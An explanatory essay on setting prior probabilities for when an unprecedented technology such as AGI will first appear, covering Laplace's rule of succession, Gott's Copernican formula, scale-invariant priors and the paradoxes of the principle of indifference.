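# How to set a prior on when an unprecedented technology will appear

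## What a forecast of a first appearance consists of

Technology forecasters estimate how the cost, performance and use of machines will change. Sometimes people also want to know when something that has never existed will first appear, such as commercial fusion power or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Most of the recent literature on this problem concerns AGI. To make any such forecast, a forecaster needs some idea of how probable each date is before looking closely at the technology itself.

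For many events, a forecast can start from a count of past occurrences. To estimate the chance of rain on a June day, a forecaster can look up how often it rained in past Junes. The first appearance of a technology has no past occurrences to count. While a forecast is still useful, the record contains only years in which the technology did not appear.

In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) separate events with a scheduled date, such as next quarter's economic growth, from events that can come at any moment. They put technological breakthroughs in the second group, with wars, floods and volcanic eruptions, and observe that the forecasting literature has mostly dealt with scheduled events. Survival analysis, which engineers use for machine failures and actuaries for deaths, does cover the timing of one-off events, but it usually works from a population in which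 many members have already failed or died. With a technology that has never existed, the population has only one member, and its event has not happened yet.

### Probability spread over dates

A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the possible periods and "never". Here is an invented example, counting years from today.

| Period | Chance of first appearance in the period | Cumulative probability by its end | Chance in the period if nothing has appeared before it |
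|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Years 11–20 | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Years 21–30 | 25% | 55% | 36% |
| Years 31–40 | 15% | 70% | 33% |
| After year 40 | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| Never | 20% | – | – |

The cumulative probability by a given year is the sum of the probabilities assigned to all years up to and including that one. The median is the year when this sum reaches 50%. In the example, the sum is 30% after year 20. If the third decade's 25 points are spread evenly, the sum grows by 2.5 points a year and reaches 50% eight years later, so the median is year 28.

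The share for "never" affects the median. If the same forecaster reports the median on the assumption that the technology does appear at some time, it falls in year 24, when the sum reaches 40, half of 80 points. The forecaster's belief is the same as the one that gave year 28. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a conditional median of this kind, since its expert panel dated AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. A forecaster who gives "never" more than 50% has no unconditional median. Hoga and Lehmann avoid having to separate "very late" from "never" by fixing a horizon and letting the probability that remains at that point cover both.

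The last column of the table gives the hazard rate for each decade, which is the probability that the technology appears in that decade given that it has not appeared earlier. As of today, the probability that it appears in the fourth decade is 15%. If it has not appeared by year 30, and we have learned nothing else, that probability rises to 33%, because only 45 of the original 100 percentage points remain and 15 of them belong to the fourth decade.

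Forecasters often derive the distribution from the hazard rate. A constant rate of 2% a year gives an 18% chance that the technology appears within ten years, and the cumulative probability passes 50% in the 35th year. The most probable single year is always the next one, because the technology can first appear in a later year only if it hasn't appeared before then. A constant rate also implies that the probability of the technology eventually appearing approaches 100%, so a forecaster who thinks it may be impossible needs a rate that eventually falls.

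A single year is a poor summary of a curve with so many features. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on when AI will transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, has published his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A newspaper could accurately report either 2028 or 2030, but most readers would then think his forecast was much narrower than it is.

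A survey median also depends on how analysts process the answers and how the question is framed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines surveys of AI researchers in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fitted a continuous curve to each person's three points and merged the curves, and both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys, asked some people for the probability by a given year and others for the year that matches a given probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

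### Prior and posterior

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before taking some evidence into account, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. The terms are relative to the evidence, so this year's posterior serves as next year's prior.

Bayes' rule connects the two, and its simplest version uses odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule says:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

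The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and a laboratory then gets a key component to work. She judges this result three times as probable if the technology will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and her probability rises from 10% to 25%.

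A colleague who started at 50% and agrees with her about the likelihood ratio ends at 75%. They saw the same result and interpreted it the same way, but they end 50 percentage points apart. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, she would have ended at 99.1% and he at 99.9%, so their starting points would hardly have mattered. Disputes about priors matter more when the evidence is weaker, and the evidence about a technology that has never existed may be very weak.

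A fictional case with invented numbers will allow a comparison of the rival starting points. In this case, people have tried to develop a certain technology for 70 years without success. What is the probability that they succeed in the next 10 years? The case resembles AI, since people usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, but it leaves out everything else known about AI.

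### Ignorance and weak evidence

A forecaster in this position has weak evidence, which favours some dates by a modest factor but leaves many dates plausible. Complete ignorance would mean having no information that favours any date over any other. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the forecaster unsure of the date, but some arguments about priors are valid only for complete ignorance.

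The forecaster in the running case already has some evidence. She knows that people are trying to develop the technology, so there is some way they could succeed, and that they have failed for 70 years. If the chance of success had been 10% every year, the probability of 70 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 1,600. With a 1% chance every year, it would have been about one half. The record alone is therefore strong evidence against a constant 10% annual chance.

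A record of 70 failures is much less useful for distinguishing between low rates. At 0.1% a year the probability of 70 failures is 93%, less than twice the figure for 1%. Yet the probability that the technology appears in the next decade is roughly 10% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower. A likelihood ratio below two is weak evidence in the sense defined above, and it is the only evidence here for choosing between forecasts that differ tenfold.

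Tom Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) forecasts AGI using an approach between priors that use no information and forecasts that examine the particular problems still to solve. His model treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials, each of which may succeed (Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2022). The chance that a trial succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed, is the hazard rate in discrete steps.

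There is also a condition more severe than ignorance. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception. Someone who cannot conceive of a technology cannot assign it a probability, early, late or otherwise. She can still hold beliefs about the event "something new turns up in the next period". Under one rule that Schipper analyses, the probability of a novelty after T periods is

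$$\frac{\alpha \times \text{novelties so far} + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

where θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the outset and α how much each past novelty raises her expectation of another. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and four novelties in ten periods, the answer is 3/11, or 27%. Nothing in the sum refers to what the next novelty will be.

An event with no precedent under one description can have many under another. Before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, no powered, controlled, heavier-than-air machine had ever carried a person. But balloons had carried people since 1783, and the aeroplane was also one of many inventions that people had pursued for decades, some successfully and others not. A forecaster in 1900 could have correctly called powered flight unprecedented and still had earlier cases to count. Deciding which cases to count is hard, and the argument for starting from reference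 classes depends on the answer.

### The threshold

A forecast of when a technology will first appear must define what counts as appearing. For fusion, the criterion might be a plant that sells electricity at a profit, which an accountant could check. A criterion like this is harder to define for AGI.

Ord's essay for Forethought compares AGI to a layer of cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. For hikers looking up from below, "inside the cloud" is a sensible idea that helps them plan their route and decide to rope themselves together. It is much less useful at the cloud's edge, where visibility falls so gradually that they can't say at any step that they have just entered. Later they all agree that they are above the cloud. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AGI has arrived.

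People spent much of 2026 debating whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Erika Johnson's account for their university describes three ascending levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance across several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. The four academics hold that current language models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no test for it is generally accepted.

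Definitions would not have ended the argument, because people define AGI differently. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first systems with a command of language, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who wants a machine that learns better than humans do from far less reading. A forecast of AGI is still worth making under Bach's definition, but it is years too late under Agüera y Arcas's. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considered only intellectual work on a computer and judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there.

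The effect on forecasts is large. AI Impacts asks researchers when two milestones will be reached. The first is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations are made of tasks, the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the second milestone requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but its definition requires only that such machines could be built. In the newest round, with answers from December 2024, the medians were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The surveyors do not know why the gap is so wide, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

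A vague threshold therefore widens a distribution, and evidence about the technology cannot remove that extra width. A vague threshold can also put some of the probability in the past. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI already exists has only 80% left for the future and for "never". To avoid this, Ord ties the date to effects that matter for planning, such as a doubling of the worldwide rate of technological progress. The running case does not have this problem, because everyone there would recognise success at once.

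People still disagree about where the forecaster should start, given 70 years of failure. Some derive a starting probability from symmetry, as Laplace's rule for repeated trials does. Others think ignorance doesn't justify any single number, so they would give a range or decline to answer. Others start from how often comparable technologies arrived, or from scenarios and causal models of what this technology requires.

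## The case for deriving a prior from symmetry

The argument from symmetry is that treating possibilities unequally amounts to claiming knowledge that separates them, so someone without that knowledge should treat them equally. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing that favours one date over another could not explain why she gave them different probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster's notes would read the same if someone swapped two dates throughout them. She should then give both dates the same probability, because any difference would depend only on their labels. If this is true of every pair of possibilities, all of them should have equal probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference.

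Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the subject, credits Pierre-Simon Laplace with a careful version of the principle, in which a probability depends on our knowledge as well as our ignorance. We know that a die has six faces and that one of them will land upwards, but we know nothing that favours any face, so we give each a probability of one in six. The principle also stops people from tilting a forecast by picking a convenient prior, because everyone who starts with the same information gets the same number.

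### Equal chances for every year

The simplest way to apply symmetry is to give each future year the same probability. If the technology is sure to appear within the next 100 years, each year gets 1% and the next ten years together get 10%. If the window is 1,000 years, the next ten years get 1%. The answer depends entirely on the window, and nothing in the running case, including its 70 years of failure, gives the forecaster a reason to choose one window over another. She still needs one, because equal probabilities for infinitely many years add up to either zero or infinity.

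Spreading probability evenly over dates also implies that each year of failure makes success more likely the next year. If a forecaster had set a 100-year window when the search began, 70 years of failure would have left all the probability in the last 30 years, with a third of it in the next ten. This is reasonable for someone waiting for an hourly train, but an invention has no scheduled time by which it must arrive.

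Laplace assigned equal probability to every possible success rate instead of every possible date. Equal probabilities for rates do not produce equal probabilities for dates, and people who think ignorance doesn't justify any single probability emphasize this conflict.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that each year of work is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. The forecaster has no idea what *p* is, so she spreads her probability evenly over all values between 0 and 1, treating *p* as equally likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51.

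If *p* had some particular value, the probability of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in each value of *p* is proportional to this quantity, so high values lose nearly all their weight as the failures mount. Her probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of *p* under these new weights:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

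After 70 failures the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after it is 1/73, and so on. The probability that all of the next ten years fail is

$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{71}{81}$$

and the probability of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

The same answer can be reached without calculus. Suppose *p* is a mark at a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Every year a dart lands at random on the line, and the year is a success if the dart lands to the left of the mark. After seventy failures, the mark is the leftmost of 71 points. Ten more darts will make 81 points, each equally likely to be the leftmost. The search succeeds if one of the ten new darts is the leftmost, and the chance of this is 10 in 81.

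People often describe the rule in terms of virtual observations. The forecaster acts as if she had seen one success and one failure before the search began, then estimates the chance of success as the fraction of all observations, real and virtual, that were successes. The virtual success keeps her estimate above zero, however long the failures go on.

In a report on AGI, Davidson applies Laplace's rule before criticising it. Davidson counts 64 years without AGI from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop to the start of 2020, and the rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

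The rule has a poor reputation, largely because of an example of Laplace's that critics have mocked ever since. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. But Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Laplace was calculating what follows from repetition alone. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on the same problem, had earlier imagined an observer new to the world who watches the sun return and knows nothing else about nature. Read this way, the rule gives a starting point to someone who will then use whatever else she knows.

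The rule's weakness is its even spread over *p*, which makes success and failure equally likely before any trial. The forecaster in the running case must therefore have started by giving people a 50% chance of building the technology in their first year of work. Zabell calls the principle of indifference the rule's Achilles' heel and thinks no appeal to total ignorance can protect it, because anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about the event. That seems right for technologies. A person who knows what it means to build a fusion power plant knows that there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, so her information is not symmetric between the two.

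The rule also assumes that the order of the trials is uninformative. Draws from an urn have this property, but research may not, since each year's researchers build on earlier findings. Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his version of the model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, so that the annual chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and then declines slowly. After a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two.

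Like a constant hazard rate, Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to a technology being impossible. If a search has failed for 70 years, the probability that it will still not have succeeded by the end of year *N* is 71/(*N* + 1), which is 7% for year 1,000 and approaches zero as *N* grows.

### The Jeffreys prior

Statisticians have proposed other ways to express ignorance about *p*. The best known comes from the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a method that would give the same result however one chose to write the unknown quantity. For a success rate, his method gives a density proportional to

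$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}}$$

which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle. Davidson interprets it as the thought that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It corresponds to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so real failures outweigh it sooner. The chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 0.5/(*n* + 1).

In the running case, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.7% for the next year and about 6% for the next ten, half of what Laplace's rule gives. Both priors are defensible ways to represent ignorance about *p*, yet their forecasts still differ this much after 70 years of evidence. The Jeffreys prior is also too optimistic at the outset, because it too gives the technology a 50% chance of appearing in the first year.

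### Gott's random moment

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it would last another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it would last another two years and eight months. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of ending between two years and eight months and 24 years from then, and it came down 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The title refers to Copernicus because he removed the Earth from its special place in the universe, and Gott denies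 that the observer has a special place in time.

In general, suppose something has lasted *T* years, and the observer is equally likely to have arrived at any point in its total life. It will last at least *t* more years only if the part already over is no more than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the whole. The probability of this is *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the probability that it ends within *t* years is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

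In the running case, the thing that has lasted 70 years is the unsuccessful search. The probability that it ends within ten more years is 10/80, or 12.5%, close to Laplace's 12.3%. Gott usually gives a 95% interval, which leaves out the first and last fortieths of the total life, so the remaining life is between *T*/39 and 39*T*. For the running case, this is 1.8 to 2,730 more years.

However, a search can end without success. Gott's formula covers every way a thing can stop, and he words his predictions accordingly. He once predicted that, within a given period, either the Dow Jones share index would have a record one-day fall or people would stop recording the index. The 12.5% likewise includes the chance that everyone gives up on the technology, so the probability of success should be somewhat lower.

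Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the formula. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By the time of the report, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the formula's predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open, a success rate of 94.55%.

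### Caves's objection

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, thinks these tests check something trivial. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he argues that the reasoning is sound for a visitor who finds a thing in progress and does not know its age. Gott, however, knew that the Wall was eight years old.

The random timing of a visit to a search has no effect on the visitor's forecast of how long the search will last, because it shifts her beliefs in two directions that cancel. At a random moment, she is more likely to find a long search in progress than a short one, because it is there for longer. Discovering that a search is under way should therefore shift her towards long durations, in proportion to their length. Then she learns that the search is in its 70th year. A random visit had one chance in 100 of falling in that particular year if the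 search will last 100 years in all, but only one in 1,000 if it will last 1,000 years. This shifts her back towards short durations in the same proportion. She is left with the beliefs she had about such searches before her visit, except that she can rule out durations the search has already exceeded.

In one of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and he wakes to find that it has run for 20. Gott's formula gives him a two-thirds chance of living at least ten more minutes, even though he knows he has exactly ten.

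In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and Gott's formula gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves (2008), in a paper also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, recalls offering Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, which Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

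Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his 95% limits would be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular dog. The forecaster in the running case likewise wants to know about one particular search, and she knows its age.

Gott's better answer is that the shifts cancel only for someone whose prior comes from data on similar cases, such as the terms of past presidents. He uses a puzzle from Jeffreys to explain why. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram with the number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, how many are there? Jeffreys gave each possible total *n* a prior weight of 1/*n*, which favours no particular order of magnitude. (Some writers call this a Jeffreys prior too.) The chance of seeing tram 100 is also 1/*n* for any total of 100 or more, so the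 traveller's new weights are proportional to 1/*n*². This gives an even chance that the town has at least 200 trams, which matches Gott's formula.

Caves reaches a similar condition from the opposite direction. He shows that the formula is a valid prediction if the prior weight on a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². Under that prior, anything that has survived to a given age, whether a week or a millennium, has an even chance of surviving to double that age. This means the forecaster cannot name any period after which an ending becomes more or less likely. Caves accepts that Gott's rule is the best bet available in such a case.

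Some philosophers have moved towards Gott. *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush 2001) called the argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Bradley Monton added a note to the paper saying he now thought Gott mostly right where no other information is available. The same year, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Kierland and Monton (2005) found faults in the details of the argument but defended what they took to be its main insight, that in many circumstances, the older a process is, the longer it is likely to go on.

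So the two sides largely agree on what to do when a forecaster has no time scale to work from, and the practical question is how often that happens. Caves thinks it almost never does, at least in human affairs, because careers and generations provide a time scale. One of Gott's predictions closely resembles the running case. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning baseball's World Series, and Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. His formula had given them a 10% chance of winning by then. Caves calculates that the chance would have been 26% if every club were equally likely to win each year, so the number of clubs in the league was a better guide than the 79 years without a win.

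Gott would not necessarily object. He says that estimates from data on similar cases can be more precise than his. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. Gott's formula gave Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Data on earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Accounting for the constitutional term limit and the risks of death and defeat narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

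Gott also refuses to use the formula at weddings, because guests come to see a marriage begin. Forecasters of technology may have a similar problem. People tend to ask when a machine will arrive just after a laboratory has announced progress towards it, or just after a field has been founded to build it, and neither is a random moment in the search.

### The length of a trial

Laplace's rule requires the forecaster to divide time into trials, but nothing about a research effort determines how long a trial should be. Davidson calculated the chance the rule would have given, at the start of the field, of achieving AGI within ten years. It was 83% with two-year trials, 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly trials.

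The rule gives success a 50% chance in the first trial, so the prior depends on how long a trial is. A forecaster who counts in years gives success a 50% chance in the first year, while one who counts in months gives it a 50% chance in the first month. Their priors are very different, even though both believe they are applying the same rule to the same ignorance.

The table adds trials of ten years to Davidson's figures and repeats the calculation for the running case.

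| Length of one trial | Chance of success in the first 10 years of effort | Chance in the next 10 years after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

After 70 years, the choice of trial length hardly matters. A forecaster who has always counted in months would have been badly wrong for decades, but her estimate today is almost the same as that of someone who counts in years. The estimates converge because they all started too high and fell as the failures accumulated, so their agreement is no sign that they are right. At the outset, the rule gave 70 years without a success a probability of 1 in 71 with yearly trials and 1 in 841 with monthly trials.

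### A prior with no unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI try to remove the arbitrary choice of trial length. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Finer divisions move the figure toward 50%.

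Their solution begins by abandoning trials. Events arrive in continuous time at an unknown average rate λ, and the probability of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The forecaster then needs a prior for λ, and Sevilla and Erdil ask for one that does not change when she switches from years to months or any other unit. Only one form meets this condition:

$$f(\lambda)\propto\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

This prior gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight, so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year is as probable as one between 0.01 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 1. Changing the unit of time multiplies every rate by the same factor, which leaves the weights unchanged. The prior is a more attractive statement of ignorance than Laplace's uniform prior, which puts 90% of its weight on annual chances above one in ten.

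The tenfold ranges continue upwards without limit and downwards towards zero without reaching it, so equal weights for all of them add up to infinity. Statisticians call such a prior improper. It can still be useful if the evidence makes the total finite, and *T* years of observation with at least one event do this. The years without events rule out very high rates, and the event rules out rates very close to zero.

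With an unprecedented technology, the forecaster has only failures to update on. Seventy years of failure multiply the weight on each rate λ by e^(−70λ), which leaves little weight on high rates. But this factor is almost exactly 1 for a rate of one in a million years, and closer to 1 for lower rates, so the infinite weight near zero remains. If the forecaster still applies the general formula with zero successes, she gets a 100% probability of no success over any future period, however long, which Sevilla and Erdil call absurd.

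They repair it with a virtual success. One imagined event multiplies the weight on each rate by λ, which cancels the 1/λ of the prior and leaves a total that is finite after any period of observation. The probability of no success in the next *t* years becomes

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

This is Gott's formula again, and the running case again gets 12.5%.

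Sevilla and Erdil offer two more reasons to accept the repair. First, Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as its trials get shorter, as the table above suggests. Second, the formula follows from a much simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives more prior weight to patterns a short computer program can produce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the full theory as a general account of how to learn from observations. The simplified form gives a sequence of *k* failures followed by a success a weight of about 1/*k*², which is the prior that Caves found implicit in Gott's rule.

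Several derivations arrive at the same number, but they support it less than independent derivations would, because they share an assumption. Sevilla and Erdil note that all such rules assume success will come eventually, and they acknowledge that the virtual success artificially makes low rates unlikely. With *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next ten years of the running case is 1 − (7/8)^*v*. That is zero with no virtual successes, 6% with a half, 12.5% with one and 23% with two. Symmetry doesn't determine *v*, so the forecaster's answer comes almost entirely from the number of successes she chose to imagine.

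### Long records and short ones

These rules work best when there is enough data to outweigh the prior. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. From the latest three such earthquakes, their prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. From the latest fourteen, which go back to 1906, their prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%.

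Seventy years without success count heavily against high annual chances of success but hardly at all against very low ones, so such a record can override a prior only where it favors high chances. A forecaster can therefore rely on Laplace's or Gott's rule if the length of the search is her main reason to doubt that it will succeed soon. If she had good reason, before the search began, to expect a long wait, both rules will make her too optimistic.

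The error is largest when the record is short. Gott's formula gives a building that has stood for a month an even chance of falling down within the next month, and Laplace's rule with daily trials gives practically the same answer. We know this is wrong because we have seen other buildings, but neither rule takes them into account. Davidson makes the same complaint about research. People knew before AI research began that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, but under an uninformative prior the only reason for doubt is the failures observed since. He instead starts from a much lower chance of success on the first trial, based on how long other projects have taken.

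## The case that ignorance supports no single forecast

Davidson lowers the starting chance by using what people know about other projects. Some philosophers and statisticians object that a forecaster without such knowledge has no grounds for any particular number, even as a starting point. To apply the principle of indifference, she must first choose one of many ways to describe the unknown quantity. If she spreads her probability evenly over one description, it will be uneven over others.

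### One waiting time and three forecasts

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a technology will first appear between 1 and 100 years from now. What is the probability that it appears within ten years?

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a technology will appear between 1 and 100 years from now, and wants the probability that it appears within ten years. If she treats all waiting times alike, the probability is 9%, because the ten-year mark is 9 years into a range of 99. But she could just as well divide the range by order of magnitude, into years (1 to 10) and decades (10 to 100). Nothing she knows favours one over the other, so each gets 50%. She gets the same answer by spreading her probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time. She could also think in rates, as engineers do with breakdowns. A wait of *t* years corresponds to a rate of 1/*t*, so the possible rates run from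 0.01 to 1 a year. Waits shorter than ten years have rates above 0.1, and these take up 0.90 of a range that is 0.99 wide, so if she treats all rates alike, the probability is 91%.

$$\frac{10-1}{100-1}=9\%\qquad\frac{\log 10-\log 1}{\log 100-\log 1}=50\%\qquad\frac{1-1/10}{1-1/100}=91\%$$

With the same information, a forecaster gets a median wait of about 50 years if she spreads her probability evenly over time, 10 years if she spreads it evenly over the logarithm of time, and 2 years if she spreads it evenly over the rate.

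Lists of separate possibilities cause the same trouble. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and we don't know which. Equal probabilities for the three countries give France one third. If we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, France gets one half.

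John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it far-fetched that any description could be favored as more natural than the rest, as a defender of indifference could claim. Most people would probably choose years over rates, but Norton uses an old puzzle about wine and water to rule out a natural choice. All we know about a glass of wine mixed with water is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our probability evenly over that ratio, there is a two-thirds chance that the glass holds more water than wine. The ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and spreading our probability evenly over that ratio instead makes the chance one third. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so neither can be more natural than the other.

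Doubts of this kind date back to Bayes, who assumed before Laplace did that all success rates were equally likely. His friend Richard Price reported, in a passage Zabell quotes, that Bayes came to think this postulate "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable".

For most unknown quantities, the starting description matters less as evidence comes in, but failures are an unusual kind of evidence. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, recount an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper that when two hypotheses both imply the same observation, making it raises their probabilities in the same proportion, so their ratio stays where the prior put it. In the running case, "it appears in year 75" and "it appears in year 300" both imply 70 years of failure. A forecaster who began by thinking year 75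 twice as probable as year 300 must still think so. The record rules out the first 70 years but gives her no basis for dividing her probability among the rest.

### Chords and cubes

The best-known puzzle of this kind comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a random chord of a circle. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? If both ends of the chord fall at random points on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value, it is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4. Norton says that Bertrand thought the question was badly posed.

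The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who discussed these puzzles in a 1989 book, gave a version closer to the problem of waiting times. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. Indifference over edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. Face areas go up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has a face area of 1 square centimetre, so indifference over area gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so indifference over volume gives 1/8.

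A visitor to the factory could settle the question by finding out whether the machines cut to a random length or pour a random volume of metal, but she would then be relying on knowledge of the factory instead of indifference. The forecaster in the running case has no such machines to inspect, unless she is willing to use the histories of other technologies in their place.

### Jaynes's reply

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people got into these paradoxes by being indifferent between the wrong things. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he argued that we should be indifferent between whole problems instead of between events. If we have the same prior information in two problems, we should assign the same prior probabilities in both. This requirement can determine a prior completely.

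Sevilla and Erdil applied this requirement to rates when they asked for a prior that survives a change of unit. For waiting times, suppose that one forecaster counts in years and her colleague in months, and that neither has any idea of the time scale. They must then use the same function *f* for their probabilities. They must also agree about the actual wait. A short interval around *t* years is an interval around 12*t* months, and it is twelve times as wide in the colleague's units. Therefore

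$$f(t)=12\,f(12t)$$

The same must be true for every other change of unit, and only a function proportional to 1/*t* meets this requirement. That function spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of *t*, so Jaynes's method gives 50%, not 9% or 91%.

It deals with Bertrand's chords in a similar way. The problem doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, so the right answer should stay the same if the circle moves slightly relative to the lines, and only 1/2 does. Jaynes adds that a person throwing straws at a circle would also get the distribution of chords that gives 1/2, unless she had microscopic control over her throws.

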